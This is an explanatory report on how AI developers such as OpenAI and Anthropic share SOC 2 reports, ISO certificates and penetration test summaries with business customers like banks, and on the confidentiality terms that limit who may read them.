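# Confidential sharing of third-party audit evidence with customers of AI developers

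## What audit evidence is and why customers ask for it

Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to those models to other businesses. Before a business hands over its data, it usually wants independent proof that the developer runs its systems with care. Accountants, certification bodies and testing firms therefore examine the developer and report what they find. Audit evidence is any report, certificate or test result from such an outside party that a developer offers as proof of its practices. The public sees only part of it. Anthropic, for instance, publishes a list of the certificates and reports it holds for its commercial products, and asks readers to request copies through its trust portal. A trust portal is a website where a developer lists its audit evidence and releases the non-public part to approved customers, who usually have to accept a confidentiality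 agreement, often called an NDA, first.

### A bank that cannot inspect its supplier

Suppose a US bank wants its loan officers to use an AI service that summarises credit files. The files contain people's incomes, debts and addresses, and the service will send them to computers outside the bank's control. The bank's security team has to approve the purchase. Ideally the team would visit the developer, interview its engineers, read its access logs and try to break into its systems, but it will be able to do very little of this because a developer with many business customers cannot give each of them that much access.

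American regulators expect banks to seek evidence about their suppliers. *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued in 2023, lists auditors' reports, certificates and the results of penetration tests (authorized attacks on a system by hired testers) among the documents a bank might review. The agencies accept that a supplier may refuse visits, or may be unwilling or not free to share what a bank asks for. In that case, they want the bank to record what it could not find out, understand the resulting risk and look for a way to reduce it, such as finding other information about the supplier, adding its own controls or monitoring, or choosing a different supplier.

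So the team asks for an outsider's report. It then has to check the report's scope carefully, meaning the products, systems, period and questions that the audit covered. For example, OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists three services under the company's information security management certificate: its API (the interface through which customers' own software calls the models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. A bank on the ChatGPT Business plan would not find its plan listed there, although OpenAI does include the plan among the products whose infrastructure an independent auditor has evaluated.

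Whatever the documents contain, the agencies hold the bank to the same duties as if it did the work in-house. Writing from the accountants' side, Bourke (2016) says in *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* that an auditor's report helps a customer assess a risk but does not relieve the customer of it.

### Four kinds of document

The customer's security team will receive or find an auditor's report, a certificate, a test report or a statement by the developer. These documents differ in who wrote them and in how much of the underlying work a reader can see.

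An auditor's report is the fullest form of audit evidence. The standard example is a SOC 2 report, for which an accountant examines a service provider's controls for security and, optionally, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A control is a rule or mechanism, such as a second login step for administrators, that should prevent or catch a failure. OpenAI has a SOC 2 report for its API and its ChatGPT business products that covers all of these areas except processing integrity.

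A certificate is much shorter. In it, a certification body states that an organisation's management system (its policies, roles and procedures for some area of work) meets a named standard. Anthropic lists one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The reader learns that the certifier was satisfied, but learns little about what the certifier examined. "SOC 2 certification" is a common but loose term, because a SOC 2 audit produces an accountant's report and no certificate, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page on software quality.

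A test report records what testers tried and what happened. The kind banks know best is the penetration test report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for stricter outside checks on leading developers, describes penetration testers as looking for failures nobody expected and chaining small weaknesses together, rather than checking whether the company meets its documented requirements. Test reports can also cover an AI model's behaviour. Outside organisations that test models or review a developer's safety practices are called evaluators, and some are public bodies. The British and American government AI institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

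A developer's own statement is not audit evidence in the strict sense, since no outsider vouches for it, but customers read it alongside the rest. The most important example is the system card, a developer's public document on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because developers often quote outside evaluators in system cards. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention evaluators only in the abstract, some leave them unnamed, and details of method are often missing. A system card presents an outsider's findings as the developer reports them, so a reader cannot easily tell what the developer left out.

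Developers' own statements can also look like outside audits. OpenAI lists Level 1 of STAR, a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, among its accreditations and writes that the registry has "evaluated" its products, but the badge on the same page reads "STAR Level One Self-Assessment".

### Who pays and who reads

| Party | Whom it pays | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: builds the models and sells the service | The auditor, and sometimes the evaluator | All of its own audit evidence |
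| Customer: an organisation that buys the service or is considering it | The developer | Public documents, and the confidential ones that the developer releases to it |
| Auditor or certification body: checks the developer against a standard | None of the others | The internal records that the audit calls for |
| Evaluator: tests a model or reviews safety practices | None of the others | Whatever the developer grants, often no more than an ordinary user gets |
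| Regulator: here, the agencies that supervise the bank | None of the others | What the bank holds, and in some cases the supplier's own records |
| Public: uses the AI or lives with its effects | The developer, if it subscribes | System cards and the bare list of certificates |

The customer relies on a report from an auditor that the developer chose and paid. Financial auditing works the same way, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, to illustrate what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Those cases concern company accounts and don't show that the auditors of AI developers are lax. Similar concerns have arisen about SOC reports, however. The AICPA, the American accountants' body that sets the standards for these reports, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that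 it is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC services. The allegations are unproven, and the notice does not connect them to any AI developer.

Evaluators are in a weaker position than auditors. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice at the end of 2025 and found that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

Banks report that they can't correct all this by refusing to buy until they see better evidence. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), four industry bodies summarise a roundtable of banks, suppliers and current and former regulators, with Anthropic and JPMorgan Chase among the participants. They write that banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere" when they deal with the few large cloud companies and AI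 developers, and that large vendors may withhold test results and performance data. These bodies have a reason to stress how helpless banks are, because they speak mainly for banks and other financial firms and are arguing that examiners should not fault a bank for lacking information that no supplier will provide. Several AI developers compete for the same business customers, but a small bank asking one of them for a special audit probably has about as little leverage as the report describes. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that executives of such banks want regulatory standards to account for the added risk.

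Regulators have more leverage than any single bank. The US Bank Service Company Act lets the banking agencies examine some suppliers directly. Participants at the roundtable doubted that the Act would help soon, because the agencies are short of examiners and it is unclear which technology companies it covers.

### One audit for many customers

Supplier due diligence is the set of checks that a buyer makes on a supplier before signing a contract and repeats at intervals afterwards. Audit evidence exists largely to reduce the work these checks take. The Consumer Bankers Association counts more than 4,000 American banking organisations that must manage the risks of their suppliers. If each of them inspected the same AI developer, more than 4,000 teams would ask to see the same access controls. Instead, one accountant can examine those controls once, and every customer can read the result. The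 Journal of Accountancy describes SOC 2 as a way for a provider to report on its controls in a widely accepted format.

The saving is only partial. The trade groups complain that banks of all sizes still send materially similar requests to the same vendors, years after SOC 2 reports became common. They propose a "common app", a single set of questions that regulators would recognise as enough for the basics, so that each bank could concentrate on what is specific to its own use. Some of this bank-specific work is unavoidable. A bank that uses a model to draft marketing copy and one that uses it to screen loan applicants can rely on the same audit findings about passwords, but the model's errors would expose them to quite different risks.

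Brundage and colleagues want safety audits to save effort in the same way. They argue that if credible outsiders audited the leading developers, businesses and government agencies could rely on those shared assessments instead of each judging frontier models alone, which few of them have the expertise to do. If something later went wrong, a customer could also point to the audit to show that it had taken reasonable care.

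That last motive already shapes how banks collect evidence. Examiners will want to see a file, and filling it with certificates makes a bank look diligent even if no one has read them. The trade groups describe examiners who treat the 2023 guidance as a checklist and demand documents that do not exist. The agencies now largely agree. In September 2026 they proposed to replace the guidance, partly because examiners and banks had applied it as a checklist, according to the National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in force until the agencies adopt a final replacement.

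The proposal would give shared evidence a larger role by allowing banks to use suppliers' audits and certificates when they monitor a relationship, and to pool their checks through a consortium. But the agencies warn that if a supplier will not provide information the bank reasonably needs, other sources may not be enough to bring the relationship within the bank's risk appetite. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) stresses that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking work, and gives November 16, 2026 as the deadline for comments.

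### Customer data and the safety of the AI

The bank's security team needs to find out whether the developer protects the bank's data and whether the AI itself is safe to use. It is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

Even if the developer's security is perfect and nobody outside the bank ever sees a credit file, the model can leave a past default out of its summary, and a loan officer may lend based on that summary. A model that summarises flawlessly can also run on servers whose administrator password has been stolen. An accountant's confirmation that the developer reviews its staff's access rights every quarter is useful evidence about the risk of a stolen password, but not about the accuracy of the summaries.

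Protecting customers' data falls within one of the four groups of risks that Brundage and colleagues say an audit of a leading developer should cover. The groups are deliberate misuse of the AI, unintended behaviour by it, failures of information security, and harms that develop from people's interactions with it, such as emotional dependence. Information security covers the theft of customer data as well as the theft or sabotage of the models.

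Safety evidence also goes out of date faster. Developers update their models continually, and a model may behave differently in different settings, so a check made before the bank signed its contract may no longer describe the system its staff are using. The trade groups describe this as a general difficulty for banks, which developed their procedures for software that changed slowly.

Supervisory guidance also gives more attention to security than to model behaviour. The Federal Reserve guidance of 2023 lists fourteen factors for a bank to consider in due diligence, including information security and physical security. The behaviour of an AI model is not listed separately, though a bank could raise it when it asks whether the supplier can perform the work as expected. The agencies have separate guidance on model risk, but they recently excluded generative AI from it, and a participant at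 the trade groups' roundtable objected to that decision. In the opinion piece *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, McKenzie (2026) describes the result as banks becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and have no real insight into.

On its own page, OpenAI lists its independent SOC 2 audit and ISO certificates under compliance and accreditation. In a separate short paragraph on model safety, the company states that it evaluates its models against benchmarks, attacks them in tests and monitors them, but it names no outside auditor for that work.

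Security and safety do overlap in places. A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so good security protects the public as well as the customer. OpenAI describes its ISO/IEC 42001 management system as covering its AI products and models, which is closer to safety than anything in a SOC 2 report. It is harder to say how much a reader can infer from this about the behaviour of a particular model.

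### Two claims about substitution

Developers already pay for audit evidence and customers already read it, so it is tempting to use it for purposes beyond data protection.

A developer that shows its customers confidential evidence from outsiders could argue that it doesn't also need to publish a system card, because the people who depend on its service have seen something better. The argument has some merit, since outsiders wrote the evidence and it can include details that no developer would put on a public website. Brundage and colleagues, who favour more openness than there is now, accept that many facts about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

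The other claim concerns the independent safety audit, in which an outside party with access to non-public information checks a leading developer's claims about safety and security. The argument would be that a developer with a clean SOC 2 report, several ISO certificates and a recent penetration test has already been audited, and that another audit would add little but cost.

The claim about system cards depends mostly on who may open the confidential documents and what those readers may tell others, while the claim about safety audits depends on what the auditors and testers examined.

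## What security audit reports and certificates contain

Of the documents the bank's security team can request, the SOC 2 report takes the longest to read but is usually the most useful, because it lists individual controls alongside what the auditor did to test them. But the developer writes a good part of the report, so a careless reader can mistake the developer's account of its own security for the auditor's findings.

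### Who writes which part

*SOC 2 vs. SOC 3 Explained* (2022), a guide by Schellman, which performs these audits, goes through the report section by section. The auditor's opinion is a signed letter that gives the scope, the period and a conclusion on whether the developer's controls were suitably designed and worked.

Management's assertion is a letter in which the developer itself makes much the same claims as the auditor. The letter establishes that the developer is responsible for those claims, while the auditor is responsible for its opinion on them. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, management has to claim that its description of the system is accurate and that its controls are sound, and the auditor then gives an opinion on those claims.

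The developer also writes the system description. KPMG, another audit firm, divides a system into infrastructure, software, procedures, people and data, and the description explains how these fit together and where the system ends. A SOC 2 audit generally covers the system behind a service, not the whole company, so an AI developer could legitimately include the servers that answer customers' requests and leave out the machines on which it trains its next model. That might not matter to a bank that cares only about its credit files, but anyone worried about the theft of model weights has reason to check the system's boundary before reading further.

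The description comes with the developer's main promises to its customers about security and the other subjects of the audit. The auditor judges whether the controls give "reasonable assurance", meaning a high level of confidence short of a guarantee, that the developer kept those promises. Every company is judged against the same criteria but chooses its own controls to meet them. Two developers with clean reports may therefore protect data in quite different ways, and one may have promised much more than the other.

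The longest section is normally a table of controls, tests and results. In a hypothetical row, the control is that the developer closes a departing employee's accounts within one business day. To test it, the auditor picks 25 of the people who left during the period and compares each leaving date with the date the account closed. The last column gives the result. Rows like this are the reason to read the full report, because they let the bank's team judge how thoroughly the auditor checked.

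### Two types and five criteria

SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's view of the controls' design on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.

Suppose the developer requires a second login step for administrators. For a Type 1 report, the auditor might check the rule and the setting on June 30 and find both in order. If someone had switched the setting off for three weeks in March, only the auditor of a Type 2 report covering that period would have a chance of noticing. Anthropic lists reports of both types, but a Type 1 report adds little once a Type 2 report covers the same system for a later period.

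The AICPA's criteria fall into five groups:

- **Security:** the developer keeps unauthorised people out of the system.
- **Availability:** the service is up and usable as promised.
- **Processing integrity:** the system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorisation.
- **Confidentiality:** the developer protects information that it has agreed to keep confidential, such as a customer's business plans.
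- **Privacy:** the developer collects, uses, keeps and deletes personal information as it has promised.

OpenAI's reports leave out the processing integrity criteria. For a bank using a service that summarises credit files, including them would probably help less than the name suggests, because the auditor measures the system against the developer's own promises. In the May 2025 text of its services agreement, OpenAI does not promise accurate output and makes the customer solely responsible for checking it, so an auditor would have no commitment to correct summaries to test. The tests would more likely cover whether each request reached the right model and whether the whole answer came back.

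### Exceptions and qualified opinions

An exception is a test in which the auditor found that a control did not work as described. In the example of the departing employees, the auditor might find that two of the 25 accounts stayed open for nine days. The auditor records this in the results column. Management often adds an explanation, which the auditor doesn't normally test.

The auditor then decides how much the exception matters. If another control limited the damage, such as one that locks accounts unused for two days, the opinion may remain unqualified (the auditors' term for clean). If the failures meant that the developer missed one of the criteria, the auditor would issue a qualified opinion, meaning that the controls were effective except in the respect described in the letter. An adverse opinion means that the failures were serious and widespread. Auditors can also decline to give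 an opinion if they could not get enough evidence.

A report with a clean opinion can therefore still list a dozen exceptions. The bank's team should look for them and check whether each one affects the service the bank plans to use. Closing a marketing employee's account late may be harmless, but the same delay for an engineer who can open customer data is worth raising with the developer.

Some companies advertise that their audits found no exceptions. CustomGPT.ai, which sells AI agents, names its auditor in *SOC 2 compliance*, gives an audit period from May 2025 to May 2026 and claims zero exceptions across 165 controls. That is unusually specific for a public page. However, zero exceptions can result from excellent controls or undemanding tests, and readers need the test descriptions to tell which. Audit firms undergo peer review, as *The State of AI* notes, which gives some reassurance,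 but peer reviewers do not repeat every audit.

### Subcontractors and customers

Few AI developers own everything their service runs on. OpenAI, for example, describes its infrastructure as running on "trusted cloud providers". In a SOC 2 audit, the developer's management can choose how to treat such subcontractors. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the subcontractor's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the developer describes what the subcontractor does and which of the subcontractor's controls it relies on, but the auditor does not test them.

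Carve-outs are common among companies that rent their servers, and they are legitimate because a large cloud provider has its own SOC 2 report. The bank also has to get that report and check that it covers the right services and roughly the same months. Otherwise, the bank has seen no evidence about, for example, who can enter the data centre.

The report a customer needs also depends on who sells it the model. The software company Salesforce passes its AI suppliers' reports on to its own customers. Its *SOC 2 Report* page for OpenAI carries OpenAI's report, and it offers a separate report, under Microsoft's terms, for Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. A bank that buys the models from Microsoft would learn little about its own service from OpenAI's report.

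Customers are responsible for other controls, which auditors call complementary user entity controls. The report normally lists them because the developer's controls work only if customers carry out theirs. The bank has to remove former employees from the service and keep its API keys (the passwords that its software uses) secret. OpenAI's (2025) data processing addendum makes customers responsible for certain settings, including how long the service retains data. If the bank sets the service to keep credit files for years when they should be deleted after a month, a clean report on OpenAI won't help it. It makes sense for the bank to assign each item on the list to a named person.

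Customers can also accidentally use services outside the audit's scope. OpenAI's services agreement states that beta services do not go through the same security measures and auditing as its regular ones, so a loan officer who turns on a beta feature may send a credit file to a system the auditor never examined.

### What a report from June shows in December

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* announces a SOC 2 report for January 1 to June 30, 2025, and another for July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. Together, the two reports cover eighteen months without a gap. A customer with both can check whether an exception from the spring of 2025 turned up again a year later.

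Suppose the bank's team opens the newer report on December 15, 2026. The team can rely on the auditor's opinion for the year to the end of June, subject to any exceptions the auditor found. The report contains no test results for the five and a half months since then.

The team can still make a reasonable guess. A control that worked through two consecutive audits probably still works in December, especially if it is automatic, such as the encryption of stored files. The guess is weaker for controls that depend on people remembering to do something, such as reviewing access rights every quarter. The auditor takes no responsibility for the team's guess.

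The team cannot infer that nothing went wrong after the audited period ended. An intruder might have got in during August, or OpenAI might have moved a service to a new data centre in October. The team also can't tell whether OpenAI has repaired a weakness the auditor found in the spring. Auditors do ask management about important events between the end of that period and the day they sign, but they ask to get their opinion on the period right, and they don't test the controls again.

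Developers usually cover the interval with a bridge letter, written by their own management. It typically states that the controls have not changed materially since the audit period ended, or describes what has changed. For example, the *Trust Center* of Anvilogic, a security software company, lists a bridge letter for July 2026 among the documents that customers can request. These letters usually cover about three months. If OpenAI gave the bank a letter running to the end of September, the team would need another for the weeks up to December 15.

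A bridge letter is the developer's own statement, and no auditor signs it. It is still worth having, because a manager who signs a false letter takes a risk that a salesperson on the phone does not. The team should also ask whether OpenAI has replaced any of the controls in the report, whether it has fixed the exceptions, and whether any of the services the bank uses have moved, since a standard letter may not cover these points.

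In the same addendum, OpenAI also agrees to notify a customer "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a breach of the personal data it handles for that customer. If the bank has heard nothing by December, OpenAI probably does not know of a breach involving the bank's files. A breach may still have gone undetected, and the bank cannot infer anything about near misses or other customers' data.

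If OpenAI keeps to twelve-month periods, the audit report that includes December 2026 will cover the year to June 2027, so it cannot appear before July 2027. It may well take longer. Salesforce dates its listing of OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025 to November 7 of that year, more than four months after the period ended, though OpenAI may have given the report to its own customers sooner. Moving from six-month to twelve-month periods gives the auditor a longer stretch in which to catch a lapse, but it also leaves customers relying on older evidence. In June 2026, the newest report any customer could read covered a period that had ended almost a year earlier.

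### SOC 3, the public short form

A SOC 2 report is for restricted use, which means its auditor intends it only for readers who know the service well enough to understand it. A SOC 3 report comes from the same audit, but the developer may give it to anyone.

| Part | Written by | SOC 2 Type 2 | SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Auditor | Yes | Yes |
| Assertion | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| System description | Developer | In full | Shortened |
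| Controls in detail | Developer | Yes | No |
| Tests and their results | Auditor | Yes | No |

Someone who reads only the SOC 3 report still learns whether the auditor gave an unqualified opinion, which is the most important single fact, but doesn't get the details needed to disagree with the auditor. In the example of the 25 departing employees, the SOC 2 report includes the two late closures, the sample size and management's explanation. A reader with only the SOC 3 report sees the unqualified opinion and can't tell that any closures were late.

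Schellman recommends SOC 3 reports partly as marketing material and says they add little to the cost of a SOC 2 audit because the testing is already done. Schellman sells both, but its claim about cost is plausible, since the auditor only has to write a shorter report on the same work. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a developer that already has a SOC 2 report not to publish a SOC 3 report.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI has a SOC 3 report. StackPosture's *OpenAI*, an entry in a third-party tracker of companies' security credentials, records a public SOC 3 report on OpenAI's portal in June 2026. OpenAI's own security page lists SOC 2 but not SOC 3.

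### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for information security management systems, the processes an organisation uses to find its security risks, choose controls and correct what fails. A certificate covers that system and does not measure how secure the organisation's products are. A company could have an exemplary process for deciding which risks to accept and still accept one that a customer, such as a bank, would not.

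The certifier usually reviews the organisation's documents first and then visits to check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each year between full audits. The certificate is a page or two long and contains the organisation's name, the standard, the scope and the dates. OpenAI publishes its certificate and says it also conforms to two related sets of controls, one for cloud services (ISO/IEC 27017) and one for personal data in public clouds (ISO/IEC 27018), and to the requirements for managing privacy in ISO/IEC 27701.

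The statement of applicability fills in some of what the certificate omits. The current edition of the standard, from 2022, has an annex with 93 possible controls, ranging from background checks on new staff to the secure disposal of equipment. In the statement, the organisation records which of these it applies, whether it has put them in place, and why it has left out the rest. OpenAI's portal includes such a statement. The bank's team could learn from it that OpenAI has, for example, a control on the deletion of information, but would have to go back to the SOC 2 report to learn how anyone tested that control and what they found.

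In the December example, the bank can check whether OpenAI's certificate is currently valid, which is an advantage over a SOC 2 report, since that covers a period that has ended. If the certificate is still valid in December 2026, the certifier has not withdrawn it since June. This is mildly reassuring, though the certifier's last visit may have been months earlier and may have covered only some of the controls.

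A certificate is only as reliable as the body that issued it. The standard itself does not stop an incompetent firm from selling certificates, so most countries have an accreditation body that checks certifiers' competence and impartiality. In the United States this is the ANSI National Accreditation Board. It accredits Schellman, for example, which issued Anthropic's certificate for AI management (ISO/IEC 42001). Accreditation applies to particular standards, so a customer should check that the certifier is accredited for the standard on the certificate.

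### Penetration tests and their summaries

A full penetration test report describes each weakness, how serious it is and the steps the tester took to exploit it, so that the developer's engineers can reproduce the attack and fix the weakness.

An attacker would also want those details. Even after the weaknesses are fixed, the report shows how the developer's systems fit together and the kinds of mistakes its engineers tend to make. A developer that sent it to thousands of customers would have to trust the security of every one of them. A developer may also have a less respectable reason to withhold the report, which is that a long list of serious weaknesses is embarrassing. A customer who receives only a summary can't tell which reason led the developer to withhold the rest.

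In the security measures that accompany its services agreement (version dated November 11, 2024), OpenAI commits to running penetration tests at least once a year and to giving "summary details" on request, covering the tests performed and whether it has resolved the problems. It does not commit to using outside testers or to disclosing how many problems the testers found or how serious they were.

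An actual summary can contain even less. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2024) offers a document on an OpenAI test from December 11 to 15, 2023. Salesforce explains that the document contains no findings and only shows which tests took place and what they covered. For an outside view of how OpenAI deals with weaknesses, Salesforce refers readers to the SOC 2 report. That report is useful up to a point, but an auditor's confirmation that engineers repaired every known fault within the deadline does not show how many faults a determined attacker could still find. The listing dates from November 2024, eleven months after the test.

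OpenAI asks more of its suppliers. Under OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), companies that provide it with online services must hire outside penetration testers every year to test the service, everything the supplier exposes to the internet and its internal network. Suppliers must share executive summaries of the findings and proof that the tests took place. They have 60 days to fix critical and high-severity weaknesses that affect OpenAI's data or to explain what they are doing instead. OpenAI may also inspect their records and facilities. OpenAI's customers can inspect it only as far as data protection law requires, and at their own expense. Where the law permits, OpenAI may give them a summary of its audit reports instead.

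Even OpenAI, which has far more bargaining power than a small bank, accepts summaries of its suppliers' tests, so it is hard to treat a summary as a sign of evasion. It matters more whether the summary includes the findings. Some companies release more than a summary. Anvilogic lists its full 2026 penetration test report among the documents customers can request, along with a letter on the repairs. A bank that is offered only a summary could reasonably ask OpenAI who did the testing, which products they attacked, how many serious weaknesses they found and whether they returned to confirm the repairs. The answers would be of little use to an attacker.

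### The credentials of OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies publish lists of what they hold, and OpenAI's are the more detailed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Type 2 | Type 1 and Type 2 |
| Criteria covered | Security, availability, confidentiality, privacy | Not on its public list |
| Latest audit period | July 2025 to June 2026 | Not on its public list |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Yes | Yes |
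| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Products | Named one by one | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API |

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated July 28, shows which of eight business products are covered by SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701. Six are covered by all three: ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding assistant Codex, and the versions of ChatGPT for education, teachers and healthcare. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a service for running voice and chat agents, are covered by only two. Consumer ChatGPT is not listed, so a loan officer who pastes a credit file into a personal account is using an unlisted product, regardless of what the bank's contract covers.

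OpenAI's security page and trust portal name only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu under ISO/IEC 27001, while the July list has more products, including Codex. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI has widened the scope or now counts variants of ChatGPT separately. A bank that wants to use Codex can check the scope on the certificate itself rather than rely on this guess.

Some other items on OpenAI's list are narrower than they look. OpenAI's compliance with PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, concerns the parts of ChatGPT that handle purchases. Its entry in the STAR registry is a questionnaire that the company filled in itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* describes the answer format as yes, no or not applicable, with room to justify each answer.

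Anthropic's list is much shorter. Besides the credentials in the table, it contains a "HIPAA-ready configuration", which is a way of setting up the service for American health data, not an outsider's report. *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, from Carahsoft, a reseller of the API, concerns a certificate that Anthropic obtained in April 2026 under Texas's security programme for cloud services. It places all processing for the Claude API inside the environment that Anthropic's SOC 2 Type 2 auditor assessed, which would put the API in scope. The bank has to request the report from Anthropic to find out which of the five groups of criteria the auditor applied and which months the audit covered.

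## The confidentiality terms and what they prevent

Two restrictions apply when someone on the bank's security team opens a SOC 2 report. The auditor states in the report which kinds of reader it is for, which limits who may rely on it. The developer also requires the employee to accept a contract before opening the report, and that contract limits who may see it. People often call both restrictions "the NDA", but a reader can comply with one and violate the other.

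### Whom the auditor writes for

The AICPA's *Alert That Restricts the Use of the Auditor’s Written Communication* (2011) requires an auditor who restricts a document to state that it is "intended solely for the information and use of the specified parties". That standard was written for audits of company accounts, but the separate standards for SOC 2 reports have almost the same wording.

*Why You Can't Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report*, a guide by the audit firm Sensiba, reproduces the usual paragraph restricting who may read the report. The permitted readers are the developer, its customers during the audited period, prospective customers, business partners who face risks from the developer's system, practitioners (such as accountants) who work for those customers and partners, and regulators. The paragraph also lists what readers should already understand, including how the service interacts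 with other parties' systems, the limits of internal controls, and which controls the customer has to operate.

The restriction is meant to keep untrained readers from drawing the wrong conclusion, for example by taking a clean opinion on some of a company's servers as proof that the whole company is secure. Linford & Co, another audit firm, gives a similar reason for leaving the details out of the public SOC 3 report, whose readers may not need them or know how to use them. The 2011 standard lists as one ground for a restriction that only the named parties can obtain the criteria the auditor applied, but that can't be the reason here because the AICPA publishes its SOC 2 criteria.

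The statement mainly protects the auditor. If an investor relies on the report to buy shares and loses money, the auditor can reply that the report was never meant for investors. The statement doesn't by itself oblige the bank to keep anything secret, since the bank has signed nothing with the auditor. Suppose the bank emails the report to a second bank that is considering buying the same service. The second bank is a prospective customer and so belongs on the auditor's list, but the first bank has probably broken its contract with the developer.

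### What a trust portal shows to whom

On OpenAI's portal, anyone can view the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and read notices that give the dates of the SOC 2 audit and the criteria it covered. The SOC 2 report itself is available to customers with an active portal account, whom OpenAI calls "authenticated users", and newcomers have to request access. StackPosture, the third-party tracker, records that the report is shared under an NDA.

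e-Discovery Team's *OpenAI Adds a Security Portal* (2023), a blog post from the portal's early days, describes how a request went for one outsider. The writer signed the agreement without reading all the linked documents, filled in the form and got an instant, automatic refusal for having given a personal email address. OpenAI may have changed the process since. Checking email addresses is a cheap way to keep out people whom no employer vouches for, but it is a poor test of whether someone belongs on the auditor's list. An employee of a rival developer has a work address too, while a freelance consultant who advises a small bank may not.

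Anthropic also releases copies on request, and StackPosture's *Anthropic* records an NDA for its SOC 2 report as well.

Cloud companies that resell models have similar arrangements. Sensiba writes that Amazon and Microsoft each publish a SOC 3 report but check whether a person should have access before releasing a SOC 2 report. Confidentiality terms also cover the Azure OpenAI report that Salesforce passes on.

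| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to anyone | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, dates and criteria of the SOC 2 audit | List of credentials | SOC 3 report |
| On request or with an account | SOC 2 report | Copies of documents | SOC 2 report |
| Confidentiality terms for SOC 2 | Yes | Yes, according to StackPosture | Yes, when Salesforce supplies it |

Publishing the months and criteria of its audit, which Anthropic's public list omits, seems to have done OpenAI no harm.

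### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

The terms on which Salesforce passes on OpenAI's SOC 2 report are public. They match the Microsoft version word for word apart from the names, so they probably come from a template and reflect ordinary commercial practice more than any specific request from OpenAI. The terms on OpenAI's own portal may differ, so a bank that gets the report there should read them.

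A reader who opens the material accepts the terms on their own behalf and their employer's. The reader must also confirm that they have the authority to accept for the employer. A junior analyst at a bank may well lack that authority, in which case they are not supposed to open the report.

The purpose clause allows the bank to use the material only to evaluate OpenAI's services for use by the bank or its affiliates (companies in the same group). A yearly review of a service the bank already uses would probably count, since the bank is deciding whether to keep using it. The clause would not cover using the report as a model for the bank's own security policies.

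Within the bank, only employees who need the report for that purpose may see it, and they must have signed confidentiality agreements with the bank that are about as strict as these terms. Many small banks hire an outside consultant to review their suppliers, and on a literal reading of "employed", the consultant needs OpenAI's permission to see the report. Employees of affiliates may see the report on the same conditions, and the bank is responsible for their mistakes.

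Everyone else is a third party, and the bank needs OpenAI's written consent before it shows them anything. The bank doesn't need consent for disclosure that the law compels, but it must warn OpenAI beforehand if the law permits, and give reasonable help at OpenAI's expense if OpenAI wants to contest the demand.

The terms do not cover information that the bank already knew, worked out independently, or received from someone who had the right to pass it on. They also do not cover information that is generally known to the public, provided it became public without a breach of any duty owed to OpenAI. If another customer posted the report online in breach of such a duty, the bank would still have to keep its own copy confidential, even though anyone could read the report.

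OpenAI can enforce the terms directly, although the bank got the report from Salesforce. The terms have no end date, so they would still apply to the January to June 2025 report in ten years, when a competitor or an attacker would find little of use in it.

### Five people who might ask for the report

Suppose the bank holds OpenAI's report under these terms and five outsiders ask for it.

| Who asks | On the auditor's list? | Allowed under OpenAI's terms? |
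|---|---|---|
| The bank's outside auditor | Yes, as a practitioner serving a customer | With written consent |
| The bank's insurer | Probably not | With written consent |
| The bank's regulator | Yes, if it understands the subject | If the law compels the bank, or with consent |
| The bank's own clients | Usually not | With written consent |
| A journalist | No | With written consent, which is unlikely |

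The oddest gap in OpenAI's terms is that they don't permit the bank's outside auditor to read the report. SOC 2 auditors expect other accountants to read their reports, and the standard paragraph provides for it. The auditor can't easily get around this by opening the report on Salesforce's website, because it would have to agree to use the report only to evaluate OpenAI's services for its own firm. OpenAI would presumably consent if the bank asked, but a bank that expects to need consent every year would do better to get standing consent when it signs the contract.

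An insurer pricing a policy against data theft has a good reason to want the report, but it neither uses OpenAI's service nor advises someone who does. With OpenAI's consent, the insurer could see the report, but it still wouldn't be one of the readers the auditor wrote it for. The bank can always send the insurer the public ISO certificate.

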